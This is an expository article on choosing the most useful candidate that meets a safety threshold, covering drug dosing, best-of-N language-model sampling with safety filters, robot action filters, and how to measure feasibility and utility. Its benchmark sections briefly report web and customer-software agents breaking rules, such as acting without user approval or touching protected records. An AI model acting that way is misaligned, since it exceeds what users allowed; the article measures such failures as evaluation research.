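# Choosing the best candidate that is safe enough: feasibility rates, utility under a constraint and the cost of conservatism

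## The problem of choosing the best candidate that is safe enough

Choosing the best candidate that is safe enough is a problem of constrained selection. The chooser has a set of options and wants the most useful one that meets a minimum standard of safety. The problem arises in medicine, chemistry and robotics, and in software that picks a language model's reply. It is hard because the chooser usually has only estimates of usefulness and safety, and either can be wrong.

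Choosing a drug dose is one example of this problem. *Efficacy and safety of secukinumab in patients with rheumatoid arthritis* (Genovese, Durez and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of an antibody in 237 patients whom methotrexate, a standard treatment, had not helped enough. Each patient received one of four monthly doses or a placebo. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2026) uses the results to pose the problem of finding the dose that helps the most patients, provided that fewer than 50% of patients have any adverse event and fewer than 25% have an infection or infestation.

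| Dose | Patients who responded | Any adverse event | Infection or infestation | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 34% | 58% | 16% | No |
| 25 mg | 36% | 51.9% | 25.9% | No |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 61.2% | 18.4% | No |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 46.5% | 20.9% | Yes |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 61% | 29.3% | No |

(Cai and Kandasamy print the response rates for placebo and 25 mg the other way round; the table follows the trial's abstract.)

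The 300 mg dose helped the most patients but broke both limits, so the choice is 150 mg. That choice is uncertain because the groups were small. The trial split 237 patients into five groups of about 47, and a rate of 46.5% measured on 47 people has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true adverse-event rate at 150 mg could easily be above 50%. The trial also missed its primary endpoint, so the differences in benefit are uncertain too.

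The same problem arises with language models. A model that samples at random can give different answers to the same prompt, and software can choose among them. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, drew 256 answers to each prompt from an open model. They discarded the answers to which Llama Guard, a model trained to flag harmful text, gave a safety score below a cut-off. From the rest, they took the answer that a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored highest.

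For a robot, the candidates are short sequences of movements. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, studied policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into such sequences. On one set of simulated tasks, a policy completed 88.0% of its attempts, but only 70.5% of attempts were free of safety violations. Violations included pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm and pressing on something with more than 200 newtons. To avoid violations, Bolla sampled up to 16 candidate sequences, tried them in a copy of the simulator, and looked for one that broke no limit.

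### The formal problem

Write x for a candidate, u(x) for its true utility (its value, leaving safety aside), s(x) for its true safety, and t for the safety threshold. The chooser wants to

maximise u(x) over the available candidates, subject to s(x) ≥ t.

When people measure harm instead of safety, as with adverse events, only the direction of the inequality changes. If there are several limits, a candidate must meet all of them. A candidate that truly meets the threshold is *feasible*.

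The chooser cannot observe u or s directly, only a *proxy* for each, which is a learned or approximate score, û(x) for utility and ŝ(x) for safety. The usual procedure uses these proxies in place of the true values. It marks a candidate as *accepted* if ŝ(x) ≥ t, and returns the accepted candidate with the highest û(x). If it accepts no candidate, it returns nothing, which is called *abstention*. *BRADSHAW* describes the drug company GSK's automated molecular design system of the same name, which follows the same order. It applies a mandatory filter on predicted properties and undesirable chemical structures, then ranks the remaining compounds.

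Infeasible candidates can be accepted and feasible ones rejected, as happens with heart safety in drug development. Some compounds block hERG, a potassium channel in heart muscle, which can lengthen the QT interval on an electrocardiogram and sometimes triggers torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. Developers therefore compare the concentration that blocks half the channel's activity with the peak concentration of free drug in patients' blood. They commonly require the first to be at least 30 times the second. According to *A systematic strategy for estimating hERG block potency*, that figure came from an upper bound on the ratio among drugs with a considerable risk of torsade de pointes.

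*The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* lists 15 drugs that prolonged the QT interval in people despite a measured or predicted ratio above 30, including two with ratios above 1,000. Each is a *false acceptance*, an infeasible candidate that passes the proxy test, although faulty laboratory measurements may explain some of them. According to *Development of models for predicting Torsade de Pointes cardiac arrhythmias*, verapamil blocks the channel strongly but has no association with the arrhythmia. A filter based only on hERG would therefore make the opposite error and reject a usable drug.

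The proxy's cut-off need not be in the same units as the true threshold. Wachi and colleagues treat true safety as a yes-or-no property, while their filter scores each answer between 0 and 1 and accepts scores of at least 0.95. This cut-off does not mean that 95% of accepted answers are safe. Nobody can directly observe the true safety of an open-ended answer, so their experiments use another classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, as a substitute. They state explicitly that this classifier is not the ground truth.

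### Four candidates

A small invented example holds all of these cases. The threshold is 0.70, for the true safety and for its estimate.

| Candidate | Estimated utility û | Estimated safety ŝ | Accepted? | True utility u | True safety s | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.78 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.55 | No |
| B | 0.81 | 0.66 | No | 0.80 | 0.76 | Yes |
| C | 0.63 | 0.88 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.85 | Yes |
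| D | 0.75 | 0.25 | No | 0.85 | 0.30 | No |

The procedure accepts A and C and returns A, which has the highest estimated utility of all four. A is a false acceptance, so the returned candidate is unsafe. A chooser with perfect knowledge would reject D, which has the highest true utility but is far from safe, and choose B. B's true utility, 0.80, is the *best feasible utility* of the set. The filter wrongly rejected B because B's safety estimate was slightly too low.

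Fixing one of the errors does not necessarily help. If the chooser lowers the cut-off to 0.65, B is accepted, but A still outranks it. If instead the utility scores become perfect while the safety scores stay the same, the accepted candidates are still A and C, and A wins, 0.70 to 0.60. Raising the cut-off to 0.80 removes A and leaves C, which is safe but worth 0.20 less than B. That difference is a *cost of conservatism*. At a cut-off of 0.90, the chooser accepts no candidate and abstains.

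How a system abstains depends on the setting. A chat system can decline to answer, but a robot arm in mid-movement has to do something, so designers give it a fallback, which is another candidate with its own utility and risks. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) makes an emergency stop when no safe action exists, and Bolla's filter tries two short lifting motions when it predicts that every candidate will break a limit.

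### Best-of-N

The most common way to generate candidates and choose among them is *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates from the same source, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as widely used with language models. It is appealing partly because the developer does not have to retrain the model, but it requires N generations for a single answer.

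Roboticists have adopted the same rule. In *DiVeR* (2026), a pretrained policy proposes N movement sequences, a learned verifier scores them, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, cites RoboMonkey, a system whose action error keeps falling as the number of samples grows. Wachi and colleagues analyse *constrained* best-of-N, which applies a safety filter before ranking the samples and abstains if none passes.

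More samples also raise the chance that the set contains a feasible candidate. If each draw is feasible with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of N draws is feasible with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1 and N = 16, this is about 81%. But p varies from one situation to the next, and where it is close to zero, drawing more samples helps little. Bolla drew 64 candidates at each moment when the robot policy's default movement was unsafe. At 43% of those moments on one task set and 44% on another, none of the 64 was safe.

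### Variants of the problem

A chooser may want several candidates, as when a chemist sends the ten best molecules to the laboratory. This is a *top k* choice with k = 10. The result is then the proportion of the k candidates that are feasible, rather than a yes or no. In the table above, the top two accepted candidates are A and C, and one of them is feasible, so the proportion is one half. The effect of a false acceptance depends on how the candidates are used. A toxic molecule in a screening batch wastes a test if the laboratory catches it, but if all k candidates go straight into use, each false acceptance causes harm.

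Another variant replaces the threshold on each choice with a limit on the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two prompts and a cost score that is positive for an unsafe response and zero or negative for a safe one. A model's response to the first prompt scores −10, and its response to the second scores 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero on average cost even though its second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues use the term *safety compensation* for cases where very safe responses offset harmful ones in the average. They also describe a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

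A limit on the average is still used because it is easier to train for. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an influential method for training language models with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, starts with a constraint on every response, then relaxes it to one on expected cost because safety is hard to guarantee for every possible response. That reason is weaker when choosing from a finite list, since it is simple to check each of 16 or 256 candidates against a threshold. Whether the check is right remains an open question.

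Choosers also differ in whether they can learn more before they commit. Wachi and colleagues study a fixed pipeline that filters its samples once, ranks them and stops. Cai and Kandasamy let the chooser run new tests. In each round it picks a drug and measures either its potency or one of its safety properties. It stops when it can identify the best feasible drug, or conclude that none is feasible, at a chosen confidence level. In the four-candidate table, a second safety measurement of A and B would be far more useful than one of D. But tests can also do harm. In *Steering Frozen LLMs*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) choose among system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They note that safety-critical deployments often forbid trial and error on live users, so they begin with a fixed set of logged queries.

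### Why use a threshold at all?

The obvious alternative is to combine utility and safety into a single score, which is convenient because best-of-N can use it without modification. Zhang and colleagues use a weighted sum of the two. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, subtract a multiple of the predicted harm from the reward and tune the multiple to keep average harm within a set limit.

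The argument for a threshold is that some harms should not be accepted for any gain in utility. Under a weighted sum with any fixed weight, a large enough gain in utility outweighs a given harm. In the secukinumab data, moving from 150 mg to 300 mg adds 7.2 percentage points of response and 14.5 points of adverse events. If we ignore infections, the higher dose has the better combined score whenever one adverse event counts for less than about half a response. Someone has to choose that weight, and a small change in it can reverse the result. Utility scores learned from data add to the problem, because an inflated score can outweigh a real harm. A threshold doesn't require such a weight, and an outsider can check a single decision against it.

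Critics of a hard limit answer that it treats a near miss the same as a disaster. The 25 mg dose exceeds the adverse-event limit by 1.9 points and the 75 mg dose by 11.2, and both are excluded. A dose at 49.9% would be allowed, although a trial of this size could not distinguish it from one at 51.9%. The limit can also be set at a strange level. Here it excludes even the placebo, because 58% of the people who took it reported an adverse event. This suggests that the adverse-event rate partly measures how often ill people feel unwell. *A systematic strategy for estimating hERG block potency* makes a related point about the ratio of 30, that any threshold lets through some dangerous drugs and stops some harmless ones, and that the right balance between these errors may depend on the use.

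Medicinal chemists have partly moved to graded scores for this reason. According to *Challenges in natural product-based drug discovery assisted with in silico-based methods*, one such score, the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness, tolerates one poor property in a molecule whose other properties are close to ideal. This tolerance is useful when the poor property is an awkward molecular weight, but much less useful when it is toxicity.

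Some designs keep a limit but lower a candidate's score gradually as it approaches that limit. The software in *Moldrug algorithm for an automated ligand binding site exploration* converts each property into a desirability between 0 and 1 and combines them in a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any one property makes the total zero. Suppose that desirability is 1 for adverse-event rates up to 40%, then falls linearly to 0 at 60%. The 150 mg dose then scores about 0.68 and the 25 mg dose about 0.41, while the 75 mg and 300 mg doses score 0. Peng and colleagues instead count only the amount by which a cost exceeds the limit, so a large violation weighs more than a slight one and extra safety elsewhere earns no credit.

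The objection about near misses is strongest where harm comes in degrees and the measurements are noisy, as with side effects counted on a few dozen patients. It is weaker where harm changes abruptly at the limit, such as the load at which a part snaps. Even then, the chooser can only estimate whether a candidate is within the limit.

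## How feasibility and utility are measured

A selector works from estimates, but an evaluator can often learn more afterwards by running the true safety test on every chosen candidate or asking people to read the answers. The evaluator then summarizes the results in a few numbers. Two sensible summaries of the same results can rank two selectors in opposite orders, often only because they divide by different totals.

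Suppose two selectors face the same ten tasks. Selector A always returns a candidate. Seven of its choices are feasible, with a mean utility of 0.9, and three are infeasible, with a utility of 1.0 each. Selector B returns feasible candidates on six tasks, with a mean utility of 0.8, and abstains on the other four.

For each of the n tasks, let r be 1 if the selector returns a candidate and 0 if it abstains. Let f be 1 if it returns a feasible candidate and 0 otherwise. Let u be the true utility of the choice, and let c be a penalty for one violation. Each sum runs over the tasks.

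| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Σr / n | 100% | 60% |
| Feasibility rate per choice | Σf / Σr | 70% | 100% |
| Feasibility rate per task | Σf / n | 70% | 60% |
| Violations per task | Σ(r − f) / n | 30% | 0% |
| Mean utility of all choices | Σru / Σr | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Mean utility of feasible choices only | Σfu / Σf | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mean utility per task, with zero for violations and abstentions | Σfu / n | 0.63 | 0.48 |
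| The same, minus a penalty c per violation | Σ[fu − c(r − f)] / n | 0.63 − 0.3c | 0.48 |

### Feasibility rates and their denominators

B's feasibility rate is 100% per choice and 60% per task, while A's is 70% by either measure, so which selector looks safer depends on the denominator. The rate per choice is useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have received, but a selector can reach 100% by answering one easy task and abstaining on the rest. The rate per task prevents this, but it counts B's four abstentions as if they were unsafe answers. Reporting coverage and violations per task together avoids both problems.

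An evaluator can also compute the feasible share of the whole pool before selection. This per-candidate rate is the baseline for judging the other rates. A's 70% is good if 5% of the pool was feasible but poor if 80% was.

Researchers who study optimisation algorithms often count whole runs instead. An optimiser tests a candidate and uses the result to propose the next, and a single run may test thousands. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018), a critical review, describes the CEC competitions, which run each algorithm 25 times on each problem. The competitions define the feasibility rate as the share of runs that find at least one feasible solution. The organisers used it to replace a stricter success rate once they no longer had the true optimum of each problem to compare against.

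A rate per run can reach 100% and still not be very informative. *GNBG-C* (Ghasemzadeh, Babakhani and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator of test problems that shows why. The generator starts from an objective function whose best point is known and adds constraints written relative to that point, so the point always satisfies them. A shared multiplier then loosens or tightens most of the constraints until roughly the requested share of 2,048 sample points is feasible. A researcher can therefore shrink the feasible region without changing the objective.

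On average, about 24% of the search space was feasible in the "loose" problems and about 0.6% in the "strict" ones. All eight optimisers that Ghasemzadeh and colleagues tried found a feasible solution in all 450 runs on both kinds. This was not difficult, because each run tested 10,000 candidates, and random guessing would be expected to find about 60 feasible ones even in the strict problems.

The term "feasibility ratio" has at least three meanings in this literature. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues use it for the feasible share of the search space, which is a property of the problem, not the optimiser. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018), which covers problems that change over time, uses it for the share of time periods with a feasible solution. Om, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable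 Constrained Black-box Optimization*, report a feasibility ratio for each batch of candidates.

Their method, CiBO, is similar to the selection procedure in the previous section. It trains models to predict the objective and the constraints, generates ten times as many candidates as it can test, and keeps those with the best predicted score after a penalty for predicted violations. It then tests the chosen batch with the true functions. The feasibility ratio is therefore the share of chosen candidates that the true test finds feasible.

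On a standard 200-variable test function, with 100 candidates per batch, CiBO's ratio came close to 1 within 5 to 10 batches. The older methods that reached that level needed about twice as many. On a task of steering a rover around 15 obstacles, most competitors never passed 0.4. Plotting the ratio by batch is more informative than averaging it over the run, because the plot separates early mistakes from the level the method finally reaches. But if each infeasible test does real damage, the early batches matter as much as the late ones.

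Feasibility needs a stated tolerance when a computer does the arithmetic. *A Bayesian approach to constrained single- and multi-objective optimization* (2015) accepts a solution if it violates no constraint by more than 10⁻⁵, whereas Ghasemzadeh and colleagues allow a total violation of only 10⁻¹⁰. A solution that violates a single constraint by 10⁻⁶ would therefore be feasible under the first tolerance but not the second.

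### Size of violation

None of these rates measures the size of a violation, which is max(0, t − s), the amount by which true safety s falls below the threshold t. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and A's three infeasible choices have true safety of 0.69, 0.65 and 0.10. The violations are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.60, which total 0.66, for a mean of 0.066 over the ten tasks or 0.22 over the three violations. A selector whose ten choices each fell short by 0.066 would have the same total and the same mean per task, so an evaluator who cares about rare, severe failures also needs the largest violation.

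With several constraints, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine them. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues write each constraint as g(x) ≤ 0 and add up the positive parts, Σ max{g(x), 0}. This total depends partly on how the constraints are written. Their generator can insert redundant constraints, each a slightly looser copy of an existing one. The copies exclude no additional candidates, but a candidate that breaks both the original and the copy gets a larger total. The total also depends on the constraints' units. In their "ill-scaled" problems, the coefficients range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴, and a few constraints with large values can dominate the sum.

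Ascia, Raponi and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization*, rank infeasible candidates by their largest single constraint violation instead of the sum of violations. Their algorithm first divides each constraint's values by the largest magnitude seen among those candidates, which removes the difference in units.

When a system makes repeated decisions, its violations can be added up over time. *Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (Du, 2025) studies a lender that sets a cut-off on a credit score. The acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most 2 percentage points, and the lender must accept between 30% and 99% of all applicants. In a simulation based on German credit records, an algorithm that ignored the constraints accumulated a violation of 622, a penalty-based algorithm 179, and Du's method 31. These totals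 can only grow, so they are comparable only between runs of equal length. They also combine violations made during learning with those that remain afterwards. Over the last 200 rounds, the two groups' acceptance rates under Du's method differed by 1.3 points on average, which is within the limit.

### Utility under the constraint

The mean utility of all choices is a poor guide because violations can raise it. A's feasible choices average 0.90, and including its three infeasible ones raises the mean to 0.93. Averaging only over feasible choices stops violations from raising the score, but it also ignores the failures. A's 0.90 and B's 0.80 also come from different sets of tasks. The comparison is unfair to B if B abstained on easy tasks where it would have scored well, and unfair to A if B abstained on hard ones. Comparing the two on tasks where both made a feasible choice is fairer, though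 it leaves fewer tasks.

Averaging quality over only the runs that found a feasible solution can hide differences in how often optimisers succeed. In *GNBG-C*, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues measure quality as the gap between the best feasible solution a run found and the known optimum. On the ill-scaled problems, two of the optimisers had nearly the same mean gap, 48.1 for the differential-evolution routine in the software library SciPy and 46.5 for ISRES, an evolutionary algorithm. But the SciPy routine found a feasible solution in only 390 of its 450 runs, and its mean covers only those 390, while ISRES found one in all 450.

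Ghasemzadeh and colleagues print the number of feasible runs next to each mean. They also report an attainment rate, the share of all 450 runs that ended within a given distance of the optimum. At a distance of 50, the rate was 52.4% for the SciPy routine and 63.1% for ISRES. Of the eight optimisers, the SciPy routine had the shortest average time to a first feasible solution, again calculated only from the runs that found one.

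**Scoring failures as zero** keeps every task in the denominator. The resulting score equals coverage times the feasibility rate per choice times the mean utility of feasible choices, all of which are in the table. Comparing these factors shows where each selector loses points. A scores 1.0 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and B scores 0.6 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Abstentions and violations both score zero. If A had abstained on the three tasks where it returned something unsafe, it would still have 0.63, so a developer who tunes a selector on this measure has no reason to prefer abstaining to returning an unsafe answer. Filling in a zero also assumes that zero means roughly "as good as no answer". Many reward models' scores have no such natural zero and can be negative, so a zero may rank an abstention above a good answer.

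**Penalizing violations.** A penalty of c per violation separates the two kinds of failure. If an infeasible choice earns no utility and incurs the penalty, A scores 0.63 − 0.3c and B still scores 0.48, so B leads once c exceeds 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. If the infeasible choice keeps its utility of 1.0 and incurs the penalty, A scores 0.93 − 0.3c, and B leads only once c exceeds 1.5. Reporting only "a penalty of 1 per violation" therefore leaves the winner undetermined.

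Du uses a utility of this general form for the lender, which gains 1 for accepting a good applicant, loses c for accepting a bad one, and gets zero for a rejection. Any such penalty requires a judgment about how much benefit offsets a given harm, which a threshold was supposed to avoid. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the break-even point, the penalty at which A and B have equal utility. Readers who think one violation outweighs half the value of a perfect answer can then pick B, and others can pick A.

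Optimisation objectives often have no meaningful zero, so some researchers score an infeasible result by substituting a bad value. Ascia and colleagues formally define the score of a feasible recommendation as its regret, the difference between the recommended solution and the true optimum, and the score of an infeasible one as its largest constraint violation. Because regrets and constraint violations can't be averaged together, in their experiments they instead give an infeasible result the worst objective value that any compared method produced on that problem. Om and colleagues do the same.

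A method's average then depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Adding one very bad method can worsen the score of every method that ever failed to find a feasible solution, even though those methods have not changed. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* uses a local version of the rule, substituting the worst solution in the algorithm's own current population.

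In their final tables, Ascia and colleagues print "n/a" where a method returned no feasible solution, which is clearer than substituting a number. On problems with 40 variables and 39 constraints, the older method, SCBO, gets "n/a" on all nine functions, and their own method, FuRBO, gets it on one. But where a cell holds a number, the table does not show how many of the 30 runs ended with a feasible solution.

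### Shortfall from the best feasible utility

To measure how far a selector falls short of the best it could have done, an evaluator computes the mean of u* − fu, where u* is the best feasible utility of each task. The averages above don't measure this shortfall. If u* is 0.95 on all ten tasks, A's shortfall is 0.32 and B's is 0.47.

Now suppose no candidate was feasible on the three tasks where A chose an unsafe one, and B abstained on all three. A selector with perfect knowledge would also have abstained, so u* is zero on those tasks. A's shortfall drops to 0.035 and B's to 0.185. A now looks almost perfect, although it returned three unsafe candidates when it could have abstained. The shortfall should therefore be reported with a violation count.

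Du finds the best feasible cut-off by trying a series of fixed cut-offs and measuring each in the long run. In a simulation based on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the penalty-based algorithm came within 0.005 of the best feasible reward. But over the last 200 rounds, its acceptance rates for the two groups differed by an average of 4.0 percentage points, above the limit of 3.

Evaluators seldom know u* outside test problems and small finite lists. Generated problems supply it, but in *GNBG-C* the constraints never exclude the best point of the unconstrained problem, so the best feasible utility always equals the best utility overall. These problems are well suited to studying how optimisers find feasible regions, but they cannot be used to measure how much utility a chooser with perfect knowledge loses because of a threshold, since that loss is always zero.

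### Joint success

Many tasks are either completed or not. For these, the natural measure is joint success, the share of tasks that the system completes without a violation. It equals the zero-filled mean utility when every utility is 0 or 1. Roboticists call the same idea safe task completion.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) measures how often web agents, programs that carry out tasks in a browser, complete tasks without breaking rules. Its 375 tasks come with 3,057 rules, such as asking the user before deleting a record. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking any rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation.

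Joint success falls as the number of rules rises. In the same tests, it was 18.2% on tasks with one active rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Levy and colleagues also report violations divided by the number of rules of each type. This rate can be low even when an agent breaks a rule on many tasks. Their tasks have about eight rules each, so an agent that broke each rule 5% of the time, independently, would break at least one on about 34% of tasks.

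Separate figures for completion and compliance cannot replace a figure for how often an agent achieves both. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on customer-management software, has 165 tasks with at least one forbidden action or protected record. On average, the models passed the safety checks on 91.2% of these tasks and fully succeeded on 66.8%. So on about a quarter of the tasks, an agent broke no checked rule but still failed to do the job properly, and even an agent that did nothing would pass every check of this kind.

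If a system completes a share C of tasks and complies on a share P of the same tasks, the share on which it does both can be anywhere from max(0, C + P − 1) to min(C, P). *HarmonyGuard* (2025), which proposes a safety method for web agents, avoids this uncertainty by defining a joint rate alongside the completion and compliance rates, all over the same N tasks.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) also scores both outcomes on the same runs. The design is useful, but the ranking deserves some caution because the researchers work for Wajo, whose assistant Fo is the product under test. Some tasks contain a trap, such as a request that seems to call for sending an email the user has not approved. GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the plain models compared with Fo, met the goal in 77% of trap runs and avoided a violation in 59%. Given only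 those two rates, it could have met the goal without a violation in anywhere from about 36% to 59% of runs. The measured rate was 48%, against 85% for Fo.

Each trap has a matched control, a nearly identical task in which acting is correct. The controls make it possible to detect a system that stays safe by holding back. Fo acted on 91% of them, slightly less than the plain models' 94% to 95%. It also asked the simulated user more questions. On the controls, where the user always agreed, it needed 0.42 replies per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 for the plain models.

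Even this design misses some losses in utility, because a yes-or-no goal does not measure whether a result is slightly worse. Olieslagers and colleagues found that when Fo's privacy filter changed a message, it usually removed a detail the user had wanted to share, such as travel dates. No graded outcome changed, but the recipient sometimes lacked information.

### Measures for a set of k candidates

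For a top-k choice, the share of picks that are feasible can differ greatly from the chance that at least one pick is feasible. If each of ten picks is feasible with probability 30%, independently of the others, the expected share is 30%, but the chance of at least one feasible pick is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The chance that all ten are feasible is about six in a million.

The chance that a set of ten picks contains at least one feasible candidate depends on whether the picks are independent. If they are near-copies that succeed or fail together, the expected share of feasible picks is still 30%, but the chance of at least one is also only 30%. Candidates from one model, or molecules built on one scaffold, often resemble each other, so evaluators should count the sets that contain a feasible pick instead of calculating that chance from the share.

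The chance of at least one feasible pick suits a process that tests all k picks and keeps the best one that passes, as an optimiser does. With 50 candidates per batch, a method whose feasibility ratio stays at 0.4 on the rover task still has 20 collision-free paths to choose from. The share of feasible picks suits a process in which every pick goes into use or every failed test is expensive. Statisticians call the expected infeasible share of a selected set the false discovery rate.

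Some users need every attempt to succeed. Levy and colleagues define all-pass@k as the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k runs. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each run will almost always complete a given task at least once in five runs, but will complete it in all five only 59% of the time.

When sets differ in size, the feasibility rate again depends on the choice of denominator. Suppose one set holds ten picks, nine of them feasible, and another holds a single infeasible pick. Pooling the picks gives a rate of 9 out of 11, or 82%, while averaging the two sets' rates gives 45%.

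### Sampling error

B made no unsafe choices, but it made only six choices in total. If a selector's true violation rate is p and its choices are independent, the probability of n choices without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation rate that is still plausible after n clean choices. For n = 100, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3%. This limit is roughly 3/n, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean choices to support a claim of fewer than one violation in a thousand.

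The bound for B's six choices is 39%. A's three violations do not settle the comparison either, because if both selectors had the same true violation rate, all three violations among the sixteen choices would be A's about 21% of the time. Abstention makes the comparison harder, because a selector provides evidence about its violations only when it answers. At 60% coverage, an evaluator needs about 167 tasks to observe 100 choices.

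Repeated runs of one task are not independent trials. Olieslagers and colleagues reviewed the violations their graders had flagged and found no clear harm in 172 trap runs of Fo. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on the rate of clear harm would be about 1.7%. But they came from 60 tasks, each attempted three times. If the three attempts at a task always ended the same way, there would effectively be only 60 trials, and the bound would be about 5%. Olieslagers and colleagues therefore use the task as the unit of analysis and limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested.

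The 450 runs per optimiser in *GNBG-C* are likewise 30 repetitions on each of 15 problems. They show precisely how much an optimiser's results vary by chance on those problems, but give a less precise estimate of its performance on new ones.

### A safety judge separate from the filter

Every measure so far requires the evaluator to know which choices are feasible. If the filter that accepted the candidates is also used to evaluate them, the feasibility rate per choice is always 100%, because each choice has already passed the filter's cut-off. Wachi and colleagues therefore used a different classifier for evaluation.

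Optimisation benchmarks avoid the problem because the constraint is a formula that anyone can compute. Om and colleagues choose candidates with learned predictions and grade them with the true functions. Tests of agents can come close to this when the outcome is recorded. Olieslagers and colleagues check the simulated businesses' bookings and every mailbox after each run, and use language models, from two different families, only for what those checks cannot settle. In *HarmonyGuard*, fixed rules determine every figure on one of the two test suites, but a language model judges compliance on the other.

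A judge's errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of choices are truly unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of safe choices. It will flag about 2.9% of all choices (0.9% + 1.98%), nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flags will be false alarms. A judge that misses the same kinds of violation as the filter will instead undercount them, because it will overlook the unsafe choices that the filter let through.

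The usual remedy is to read a sample by hand. Olieslagers and colleagues read every violation their graders had flagged and separated the clear harms from disputable cases, grading errors and faults in the test software. They judged 34 of GLM 5.3 Flash's 72 flagged runs to be clear harms, and none of Fo's 10. They also found four violations in the plain models that the graders had missed, and none in Fo. Some of these cases call for judgement, so the result would have been more convincing with readers who had no stake in the product.

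The judge should also examine some of the candidates that the filter rejected. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether B's four abstentions avoided unsafe answers or discarded good ones.

### A minimum set of figures

An evaluation that allows readers to compare selectors needs at least the following:

- the number of separate tasks and of runs per task, with the feasible share of the candidate pool if the evaluator can measure it
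- coverage, as a count over all tasks
- violations, as a count over the choices made, with an upper bound
- the largest violation, where safety comes in degrees
- the mean utility of feasible choices, and the mean over all tasks with the rule for violations and abstentions written out (for tasks that are simply done or not, joint success replaces the second figure)
- the penalty per violation at which the ranking changes
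- the shortfall from the best feasible utility, where that is known
- for sets of k candidates, both the feasible share and the proportion of sets with at least one feasible candidate
- who or what judged safety, how it differs from the filter, and how often it was wrong on cases that people checked.

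## Why top-ranked candidates break the threshold more often

Developers usually test a safety filter on a whole pool of candidates, but a selector returns only the top candidates, whose feasibility rate can be much lower. This can happen because the top scorers had lucky errors, because useful candidates tend to be dangerous, or because the best choice lies at the threshold. Each cause can occur without the others, even in a fixed pool.

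### Lucky errors

If ten candidates have the same true value, and each has an unbiased estimate with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by 1.54 on average. This happens because the top candidate is the one with the most favorable error. With 100 candidates, the average excess is about 2.5. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

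The size of the excess follows from the distribution of the largest error. If Φ(z) is the probability that one error is below z, the probability that all n independent errors are below z is Φ(z)ⁿ. For n = 100, this probability is one half at z ≈ 2.46, so the winner's error is at least that large half the time.

A short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out, shows that the effect does not depend on the normal distribution or on equal true values. Let i be the candidate with the highest estimate and j the candidate with the highest true value. Then û(i) ≥ û(j) and u(i) ≤ u(j), so

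û(i) − u(i) ≥ û(j) − u(j).

The right-hand side is the error of the truly best candidate. Which candidate is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so its error averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the estimates sometimes rank another candidate first.

The excess shrinks when the candidates' true values are further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an example with three candidates whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ. The winner's average excess is 0.85 at Δ = 0, 0.54 at Δ = 1 and 0.07 at Δ = 3. The original paper showed a much faster fall because of a mistake in the simulation. Errors that all candidates share also reduce the excess, because they shift every estimate together and give no candidate an advantage.

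Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, express the excess as a formula. If true values in the pool have standard deviation s and each candidate's own error has standard deviation e, both normally distributed, the winner's average excess is

κ e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is 1.54 for ten candidates. With s equal to e, the excess is about 1.09e. With s three times as large as e, it is about 0.49e.

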